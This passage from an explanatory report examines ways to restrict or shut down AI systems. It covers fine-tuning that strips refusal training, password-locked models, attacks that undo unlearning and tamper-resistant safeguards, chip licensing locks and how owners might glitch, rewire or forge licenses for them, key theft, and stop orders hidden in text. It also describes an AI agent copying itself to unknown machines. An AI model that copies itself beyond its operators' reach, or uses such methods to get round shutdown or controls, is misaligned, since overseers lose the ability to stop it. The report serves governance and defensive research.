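Since nobody can recall the file, researchers have tried to build the restriction into it. The simplest approach is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this through fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on their own examples. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this takes only a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes. He adds that customers can fine-tune many closed models through the developer's own service, and that researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than 20 cents. OpenAI, though, can inspect the examples or close the service.

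A stronger lock would make the model perform badly on a task unless the user supplies a secret password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mainly to study whether developers can detect hidden abilities. A few good demonstrations of the locked task were often enough to restore the ability without the password, because the locking had taught the model when to use the skill but had not removed it from the weights.

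Unlearning goes further and tries to damage the knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

Other researchers repeatedly simulate, during training, a user trying to restore the dangerous ability, and adjust the weights so that the attempt fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that models trained this way withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) reexamined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack, in some cases only a different random seed, could defeat protection that had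 looked durable. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep trying attacks that the developer did not anticipate.

### Removing knowledge before release

The most durable restrictions come from keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, without measurably reducing the models' other abilities. The restriction lasted through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, making it more than ten times as durable as methods applied after training.

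This barrier still takes little computing to overcome. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or roughly half a day on one leading AI chip. A larger model would need more, and the attacker would also have to collect the text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a user with the right documents, or a model that can search for them, gets around much of the protection.

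Filtering also depends on correctly sorting an enormous amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to tolerate sorting mistakes. The researchers steered the unwanted knowledge into a designated group of weights during training, then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a standard unlearning method. They tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a model with only 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, so the method may behave differently in a model thousands of times larger.

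All these methods require the developer to decide before release which abilities are too dangerous, and the decision applies to everyone. A hosted model can have a Fable tier for the public and a Mythos tier for verified biologists, but a filtered open model lacks the same knowledge whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist is using it, unless the researcher retrains it. Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, because most of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

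### How far open-weight models trail

The value of shutting down a closed model depends partly on how soon people can download an equivalent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated this delay using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

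By those figures, open-weight models would match Fable 5, a closed model released on June 9, in early September on general tests and by about the end of the year in cybersecurity. Benchmarks measure the gap imperfectly, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. There may be no gap on some tasks, since Anthropic says an earlier Kimi model could match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities behind the June suspension.

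A shutdown still stops a particular system that has gone wrong, such as an agent breaking into computers, whatever models other people can download. But it keeps a capability from attackers for only a few months. Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws, provided the order does not cut them off too, as the June order did.

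## Off switches built into AI chips

Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run them without the developer, but still needs chips. The strongest models run on AI accelerators, processors that specialize in the arithmetic behind AI, which are far harder to make than weights are to copy. Nvidia designs most of them, and as of 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips this advanced, according to Ansari. Several researchers therefore want to enforce restrictions inside the chip, which would stop computing unless an authority kept renewing its permission.

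### How a chip license works

A chip's owner could block a kill command by disconnecting and shielding the chip, so Petrie instead uses an expiring license, a scheme researchers call offline licensing. The chip doesn't need a constant connection because the license is a small file that can reach it by any route.

One renewal takes six steps:

1. The chip generates a random nonce and passes it to the owner's software.
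2. The owner sends the nonce to the authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against the public key in its own circuits and confirms that the license matches the nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero whenever the power comes on.
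6. Each operation subtracts one from the counter. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

The allowance in this design counts operations, not elapsed time. For a circuit that performs one operation per clock cycle at 1.7 GHz, a day's allowance would be about 147 trillion operations. An owner who kept the chip powered but idle could save that allowance for months, so the authorizer would know how much computing the owner had left but not when the owner would do it. A power cut resets every counter to zero, so a data center with days of allowance left would need new licenses before it could restart.

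Designers could instead meter quantities such as energy, the volume of data moving to and from memory, or clock ticks. O'Gara and colleagues report that Petrie's earlier work favored clock ticks because they are easy to count, hard to tamper with and a good proxy for the arithmetic in AI training. They also see some value in using several meters at once, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

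### From a single check to thousands

In 2024, Petrie first proposed adding the lock by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions. The chip would have to accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer and block a return to older versions without the lock. It would also need protected memory that keeps a device number and a license counter when the power is off. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that its H100 accelerator already had these features, so existing chips might have supported licensing within a year.

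The firmware lock was attractive for its speed, and still is, because a firmware update is the only version of the lock that could reach chips already in use. But a chip blocks a return to older firmware only after the update is installed, so someone would have to make owners install it. The firmware lock also relies on a single checkpoint, which is all an attacker with the chip on a laboratory bench needs to defeat.

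The 2025 design replaces the single checkpoint with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and renews that allowance independently. Each also does a small job the chip needs to work. A block might, for example, route data left or right according to the first digit of its address. When the block's allowance runs out, it stops routing, and the chip's calculations go wrong. Defenders usually have to stop every attack. Petrie wants to reverse this by making the attacker defeat block after block without damaging the chip.

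The blocks take up little room. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The rest adds little, since one published random number generator uses about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The engineering is a bigger burden than the silicon, because designers have to fit the blocks in without slowing the chip, and a faulty block could disable a validly licensed customer's chip.

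The blocks' nonces are 128 bits long, so the chance of an accidental repeat is negligible, but an attacker could keep requesting new ones until one matches an old license. A million chips contain 10 billion blocks. Even if each block generated a million nonces a second, the first match with any of 36 trillion old licenses would take about 30 years on average, and it would unlock one block. The nonce generator is the weaker point, since an attacker might use heat or voltage to make it repeat itself. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness to prevent this.

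Licensing at this scale also moves a lot of data. A nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes per renewal, and a data center with 10,000 such chips sends out 1.6 gigabytes. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a chip with several hundred blocks.) Operators of sealed data centers may object, because nobody can tell a random number from an encrypted secret by inspecting it. At one renewal a day, compromised chips in such a data center would need almost two years to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights this way, though military secrets can be much smaller. If a million chips renewed daily, the authorizer would have to produce 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second, so it could hardly keep its private key offline.

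### Physical attacks and defenses

Petrie describes ways an owner might attack the blocks. The cheapest is to write software that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. This requires no hardware changes, and the same software would work on every chip of that model. The defense is to audit the chip's layout and confirm that every data path passes through several blocks.

Glitching uses a brief change in voltage or a laser pulse to cause an error while a circuit checks whether a license is valid. A laser hits one spot, but a voltage glitch can disturb the whole chip, so identical blocks that checked the license at the same moment might all fail together. Petrie's blocks would therefore check at random times. Some could also contain glitch detectors that reset the allowance to zero.

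An attacker could still work through the blocks one at a time. If each block took a minute and each false license added one day's allowance, getting through 10,000 blocks would take about a week and yield one day of computing. Losing power at any point would undo all the progress. An attacker who could set a block's counter to an enormous value would gain far more computing time, so Petrie suggests that each block keep several copies of the counter.

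A well-equipped laboratory can also rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. The common gallium type is too coarse for the smallest features of current accelerators. Petrie also proposes placing the security transistors beside the ones that do the block's essential job, so that a slightly misplaced cut ruins the chip. Extracting a secret key, the attack that broke the protected processors in 2025, would not help the owner here, because the main type of block stores only a public key.

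Sabotage during design or manufacture is harder to rule out. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, and dismantling and photographing a sample of finished chips. If a saboteur had altered 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. But the inspectors would have to spot the change among the chip's 80 billion transistors.

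A future quantum computer could also derive the authorizer's private key from the public key if the blocks use today's common signature methods. The public key and the checking circuit are permanent parts of the chip, so nobody could update them, and anyone with the derived key could license those blocks for as long as the chip lasts. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use signature methods meant to resist quantum computers, while others would share a secret key with the authorizer, which reintroduces a secret that an attacker could extract.

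One kind of off switch uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block, the authorizer keeps a copy, and each license must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After 100 monthly licenses, an owner who has recorded them all knows about half of the secret. Petrie calculates that the owner would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits to forge a license, or 2<sup>25</sup> combinations, which takes roughly a year at one guess per second.

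That estimate assumes that the owner keeps working on one nonce, but requesting a new nonce after every failure works better. The owner knows each requested bit with a probability of one half and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time, so a single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, success takes about six weeks on average. The owner would get only one month's license, and only near the end of the chip's expected life. Even so, this kind of block would need a larger secret than the one in Petrie's example.

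### Unlocking one chip and unlocking 10,000

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, rather than guarantee that nobody will ever unlock one. The main threat is a rich private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

The difference in scale matters most for physical attacks, which an attacker has to repeat on every chip. Editing 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips means 100 million edits, which would take a machine making one edit every ten minutes, nonstop, about 1,900 years. But a flaw in the blocks' logic is copied into every block of that design, so an attacker who finds it once can exploit it on every chip with little extra effort. The redundancy therefore protects well against lasers and ion beams but poorly against design errors, which is another reason to mix several kinds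 of block.

It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. Petrie says every block in one place and a majority in another. Chipmakers routinely sell accelerators with faulty sections switched off, so an owner who unlocked part of a chip might be able to run that part alone.

The 10,000 figure makes sense for training. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A leading chip can perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 10,000 chips would reach that total in about six weeks, while one chip would need more than 1,100 years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), accordingly includes offline licensing among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt large training runs.

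Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A handful of H200s can hold a compressed model with a trillion weights, so a criminal group with a strong open-weight model might need to unlock only eight chips. A laboratory could do that even if each chip took months. A lock that reliably prevents unlicensed training runs might therefore not stop a small group from running an existing model.

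### What engineers have built so far

Some parts of a chip lock are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key fused into it at manufacture, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and counters that track its arithmetic, memory traffic and power use. Through Intel On Demand, Intel sells server processors with some functions switched off, which customers can buy a license to activate. Ansari notes, as do O'Gara and colleagues, that this product comes closest to a commercial precedent. But Intel uses it to sell optional extras to customers who have little reason to attack the chip, whereas a security lock would withhold the whole processor from people who may badly want it.

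In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND cited the Intel product when they proposed an offline licensing scheme for AI accelerators. Under their scheme, a chip without a current license would run at 1 percent of its normal speed, so 10,000 such chips would do the work of 100. A slowed chip could still run diagnostics and request a new license, which would make a mistaken lockout easier to fix. However, some small models might run acceptably at that speed on enough chips.

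In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip off switches "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The rating is based on published work, so it would not reflect a secret project. Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Petrie's transistor counts come from published circuits, but nobody has reported making an accelerator with these blocks and letting a hostile laboratory attack it.

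Ansari compares the security blocks with two alternatives. Chipmakers could adapt accelerators' existing counters, which would be the cheapest option but the weakest, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. They could also seal the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate guarantee processor that inspects everything going in and out. If someone broke in, the enclosure could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeated the guarantee processor would defeat the whole system, and nobody has measured how much this design would slow the chip. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for cooperative companies within one country and the enclosure for international agreements.

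Aarne and colleagues at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the locks would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

### Nvidia's refusal and China's questions

Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 accelerator. Washington had recently agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which the company had weakened to comply with US export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in advanced chips, and unnamed American experts who it said had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology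 as mature. It published no technical evidence.

Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company post on August 5 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber argued that a kill switch in hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Remote wipe is acceptable on phones, Reber wrote, because it is optional software that the owner controls.

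The security argument against off switches is strongest for a chip that obeys a shutdown command, since anyone who learned to forge the command could stop other people's machines. A chip with an expiring license has no such command, but an attacker could still stop it by blocking its renewals or destroying the authorizer's keys. Reber's point about ownership applies to both designs, because Nvidia would be selling customers a lock that exists to override them. Nvidia has restricted its own products before, with a limiter on cryptocurrency mining in some of its graphics cards, but no government could use that limiter to switch off a customer's data center.

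The H20 affair suggests that a chip lock can reduce sales before anyone has built one. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip. China had other reasons, including promoting domestic chipmakers, so it is hard to tell how much the backdoor allegation mattered. Ansari expects many states to refuse hardware that one government could disable. A rule that several countries must agree before disabling a chip might reassure them, but nobody has worked out such a rule in detail.

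Supporters expect locks to help sales in some countries. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if US officials could locate chips and disable any that were diverted, they would have less reason to ban exports to third countries that smugglers might use. Buyers there might accept locked chips if they had no good alternative, but the chips would become less attractive as Chinese accelerators improved.

### The Chip Security Act

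US lawmakers have so far pursued the milder idea of locating chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House, and its cosponsors include Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

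In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips that companies send abroad. The term covers electronic location checks, visits to count the chips, and statements from a trusted company that it still has them all, so an exporter could comply without changing the chips.

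The amendment does not direct the department to require anything that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any physical change for location checks. (Geofencing disables a device outside an approved area.) It does not forbid such requirements either. The department would also have to study stronger protections, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, and could later make some of them mandatory. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. A Chinese official could reasonably see the bill as a first step toward remote control of chips.

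The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final defense package, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and its final text was not public as of December 4, so the kill-switch clause could still change.

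Electronic location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. Several servers together can narrow down the chip's position. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. To make the chip seem closer, the owner would need a faster route than the server operators had assumed, or the chip's signing key, which would let a different chip in an approved place answer for it.

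In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's industry group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

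On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

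Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but could leave doubt about a warehouse near a border.

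A location check alone does not disable a smuggled chip. If its new owner never connects it to the internet, the server gets no reply, and investigators learn only that a chip has gone missing. If the chip also needed a license, the authorizer could refuse to renew the license until it had verified the chip's location. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a bill in the new year to require licenses for operating advanced AI chips, with verification before a chip could connect. If passed, the bill would give the government something much closer to an off switch than the Chip Security Act does.

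### What a chip lock would leave running

A chip lock cannot single out a model, because the blocks check for a license without identifying the computation's purpose. If a cloud company rents the same machines to a hospital, a bank and a criminal group with a dangerous model, the authorizer would stop all three by withholding licenses. The cloud company could close the criminals' account instead, so the lock is mainly useful if the company refuses or is working with them.

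Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. The chip would need to recognize the weights, perhaps by computing a short fingerprint of the file. A list of banned fingerprints would be easy to evade, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A list of approved fingerprints would be harder to evade, but every company that retrained a model on its own data would need approval for the result. Whoever granted approvals would have considerable power over ordinary AI use, far more than is needed to stop one dangerous model.

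The authorizer also has to know which chips to lock, but an agent that had copied itself to machines in unknown places could be running on any of them. The authorizer could withhold licenses from every chip whose owner could not show what it was running, but this would require reliable remote attestation across whole data centers. In an emergency, many innocent users would also lose access to computing when their allowances ran out.

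Existing chips would have no lock unless one could be added through firmware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of these chips grows with every year of delay, but their share of total computing power would shrink quickly once locked chips went on sale. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would supply less than 4 percent of the total after four years. Even that small share could run many copies of a model, and unlocked chips would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the lock.

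Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would also remain unlocked. The scheme's reach depends on a few companies in the United States and allied countries making nearly all of the best accelerators. Ansari expects their dominance to weaken over about the same period that the locks would take to develop and spread.

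## Protecting the keys and the commands

A chip lock, an encrypted model in a bank's data center and OpenAI's Control Room enforce restrictions at different points, but each accepts any valid order, regardless of who sends it. An attacker who cannot defeat the enforcement point can try to steal or destroy the key that authorizes orders, or interfere with orders in transit.

### Stealing the signing key

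In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid two years later. A US government review board found that the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. Nearly a year after the attack, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

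A developer can replace a stolen key on its own servers fairly quickly, but nobody can change the public key in Petrie's chip lock, so a thief who stole the matching private key could use it indefinitely.

Petrie would keep the private key in a hardware security module so that an intruder cannot copy it. But an intruder who takes over the computer that sends requests to the module can still use the module to sign forged licenses. The module should therefore cap the number of signatures it makes each day, and the authorizer should compare the module's log with the licenses it meant to issue.

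Petrie also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. With ten keys for a million chips, a thief with one key could still unlock 100,000 chips, ten times the number that Petrie's design aims to protect. Limiting each stolen key to fewer than 10,000 chips would take more than 100 keys, and those keys would need different guardians, since a thief who can reach one key in a vault can probably reach them all.

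Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, use two levels of keys. A root key stays offline and approves a working key, which signs certificates day to day. If someone steals the working key, the authority approves a new one. The same arrangement would suit chip licensing, which needs too many signatures for an offline key. However, a chip without a trustworthy clock cannot detect that an old working key has expired. The chip could instead require a new approval from the root key, tied to a new nonce (a number used only once), after a month's worth of computing.

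### Splitting the key among five people

A quorum rule requires several keyholders to sign each order. The chip can check several separate signatures, or the keyholders can use threshold signing, in which each holds a share of one key. For example, any three of five keyholders can produce a single ordinary signature without anyone assembling the whole key.

Suppose that five people hold keys, that three must sign, and that each key has an independent 5 percent chance of theft. The thief needs at least three keys, so the probability of success is

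10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. The same sum covers lost keys. If three of the five keyholders lose theirs, the remaining two cannot sign anything, and if each has a 5 percent chance of losing a key, the probability is again 0.12 percent. Changing the number of signatures makes one risk smaller and the other larger.

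| Signatures required | Thief can sign | Nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional society for cryptographers, used a rule like the one in the last row for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and decryption required all three parts. One trustee lost their part, so the association had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three.

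The risk of theft also accumulates over time. If the 5 percent chance applies each year and nobody changes the keys, each key has a 40 percent chance of being stolen over ten years, and the chance that a thief collects three of the five rises to about 32 percent. With threshold signing, the keyholders can replace all their shares every year without changing the public key, which makes any previously stolen shares useless. A thief must then collect three shares within the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to a little over 1 percent. This works even when the public key is built into a chip.

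All these figures assume that the theft of one key doesn't make the theft of another more likely. In practice, keyholders may buy the same security module, work for the same government or rely on the same administrator. If there is a 1 percent chance that one flaw exposes all five keys, the total risk rises to about 1.1 percent, nearly ten times the original estimate.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without stealing any of its keys. Several people had to approve each transfer, but they all used the same software to see what they were signing. The attackers altered that software to make a malicious transaction look routine, and the signers approved it. To guard against this, keyholders for an AI off switch would need to check each order carefully on separately built devices. Such devices are expensive, and it is difficult to read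 orders carefully when they are nearly always routine.

### Losing the key

Accidentally losing a license key disables an authorizer's chips, just as an attacker destroying every copy would. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places. An attacker could steal any of these backups, so each needs the same protection as the original.

ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, provides a working example of shared control over keys. About four times a year, its staff and at least three outside keyholders meet in a secure facility to sign the top level of the internet's address directory. In February 2020 they could not open a safe, so ICANN postponed the signing for a few days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. The delay did not affect internet users because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks.

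### Forged, replayed and delayed stop orders

A kill command has to work on a machine that may not be able to reply. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes one designed for AI chips. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, and a small circuit that watches data on its way to memory detects it. The circuit checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip, then disables or slows the computation. The circuit is hidden from both the operating system and the model. In simulations of two GPU designs, it rejected replayed messages and took about 1,376 clock cycles to check a genuine one, which is less than a microsecond at 1.7 GHz.

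The same secret key both creates and checks these messages. If every chip held the same key, someone who extracted it from one chip could shut down all the others, so each chip would need its own. A digital signature would avoid this problem, but a common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, which would fill the whole message.

The circuit detects replays with a counter, which suits one-way messages because the sender doesn't have to wait for a nonce. A counter does not detect delay. An attacker who intercepts a genuine stop order could deliver it months later, and the chip would accept it because it has not received that number before. The sender can prevent this by following a cancelled order with a higher-numbered "continue" message, which makes the chip reject the older one. This works only if the chip receives the second message before the attacker releases the first.

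Forzani also tried hiding an order in ordinary-looking sentences to get it past an owner who filters messages. The chip recovers the order from the numerical representation a language model computes for those sentences, so the owner cannot find it by searching the text for a command. But a statistical test could detect that the sentences were unusual, and decoding them produced a recognizable pattern of activity, so an owner who knew about the method could probably block it.

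Requiring several signatures on a stop order protects against forgery but slows the response in an emergency. An operator could let one person pause a system for an hour but require three signatures for a longer stop. A forger with one stolen key could then cause a short outage, or repeated ones unless there were a limit on how often one person could pause the system.

### How long a license should last

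A seven-day license lets a system keep running through an outage of up to a week, but it also lets the system run for up to a week after the authorizer refuses to renew it. A developer can partly avoid this tradeoff by combining the license with a kill command. Connected machines then stop within seconds, and only machines that have lost or cut their connection can keep running until the license expires, though those may be the machines that most need stopping.

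The other remedy is a backup route for renewals. The satellite links and hand-carried storage devices that Petrie suggests have to carry the nonce out and the license back. If a courier takes a day each way, the operator of a remote data center must send the nonce at least two days before the license expires. With a numbered license, the authorizer can work out the next number itself, so only the license has to travel. Petrie describes blocks that keep such a count in permanent, fuse-like memory, where about 2,000 bits would cover daily licenses for five years. The authorizer could also send several licenses in advance, but it could not revoke them.

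Expiry dates cause accidents too. In December 2018, Ericsson failed to renew a certificate in its network software before it expired, and the British operator O2, which had more than 30 million customers, lost mobile data for most of a day. An AI developer that used licenses would need an alarm well before each expiry and someone with the authority to act on it.

### What browsers do when they cannot check

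Web browsers have handled the remote withdrawal of permission for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a public key. If someone steals the site's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, and the browser is supposed to check with the authority to detect this.

Most browsers accepted a certificate if the authority that issued it did not answer the revocation check. Browser makers chose this because the authorities' servers sometimes failed, and requiring an answer would have blocked many legitimate sites. But an attacker who can impersonate a website on someone's network can usually block the revocation check as well, so the check failed when it was needed. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Chrome soon stopped making most of these checks and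 relied instead on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sent out with the browser's updates.

The industry has since moved toward certificates that expire sooner. Under rules that browser makers and certificate authorities adopted in 2025, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, shut down its service for answering revocation checks in 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. Some websites therefore already renew their certificates as often as a seven-day AI license would need to be renewed.

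Web certificates are easier to enforce than AI licenses in one respect, because website operators want to obey the rules. If a site fails to renew its certificate, browsers warn visitors, but the server keeps running. An AI license that expires has to stop the machine itself, and the machine's owner may be trying to prevent that.

### Hijacked and faulty updates

A developer also uses the control channel to send new software, and an attacker who controls the updates can remove the enforcement point. In 2020, Russian intelligence compromised updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software. The attackers changed the program while SolarWinds was building it, so they did not need to steal its signing key. The company signed the altered version itself and sent it to customers as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into about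 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

Every signature in that attack was genuine. A signature shows that the company approved a file, but the file may still differ from what its programmers wrote. One defense is to have two separate teams build the program from the same source code and sign it only if the results match exactly. The enforcement point should also be small, so that reviewers can read all of its code.

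The security company CrowdStrike, which now sells a tool for stopping AI agents, caused a comparable problem by accident. On July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty configuration file to its software on Windows computers. A bug in an automated check had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

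Most companies reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest. That would have caught CrowdStrike's error within minutes, and CrowdStrike adopted the practice afterward. It would have helped less against the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

A gradual rollout is too slow for an emergency shutdown. Software updates can go out in stages while stop orders reach every system at once, provided that a stop order contains no new code and only selects an action the developer has already installed and tested, such as "slow down" or "stop". The component that receives orders should keep working when the rest of the software crashes.

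### New weaknesses in cryptography

Security modules and quorums protect a private key from theft, but they don't help if an attacker can calculate it from the public key. This threat became more serious in 2026.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack takes a few hours to recover the keys and lets the attacker sign messages of their choice, according to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). An attacker would need that ability to forge a license. No production system was affected. Anthropic's researchers also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that Petrie suggests for some backup security blocks, but full AES remains secure.

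On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard in the United States. The attack beats older methods only at problem sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said it still considered ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available but had less long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics because of the result. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

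On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This may matter more for existing systems. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which depend on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

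The announcement suggests that the problem is in one of the older public-key methods, though the companies have not confirmed this. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the National Security Agency (NSA) had three days earlier called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement. These statements are compatible, since a weakness that is impractical to exploit today can still threaten equipment that stays in use for ten years.

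### Signatures fixed in hardware

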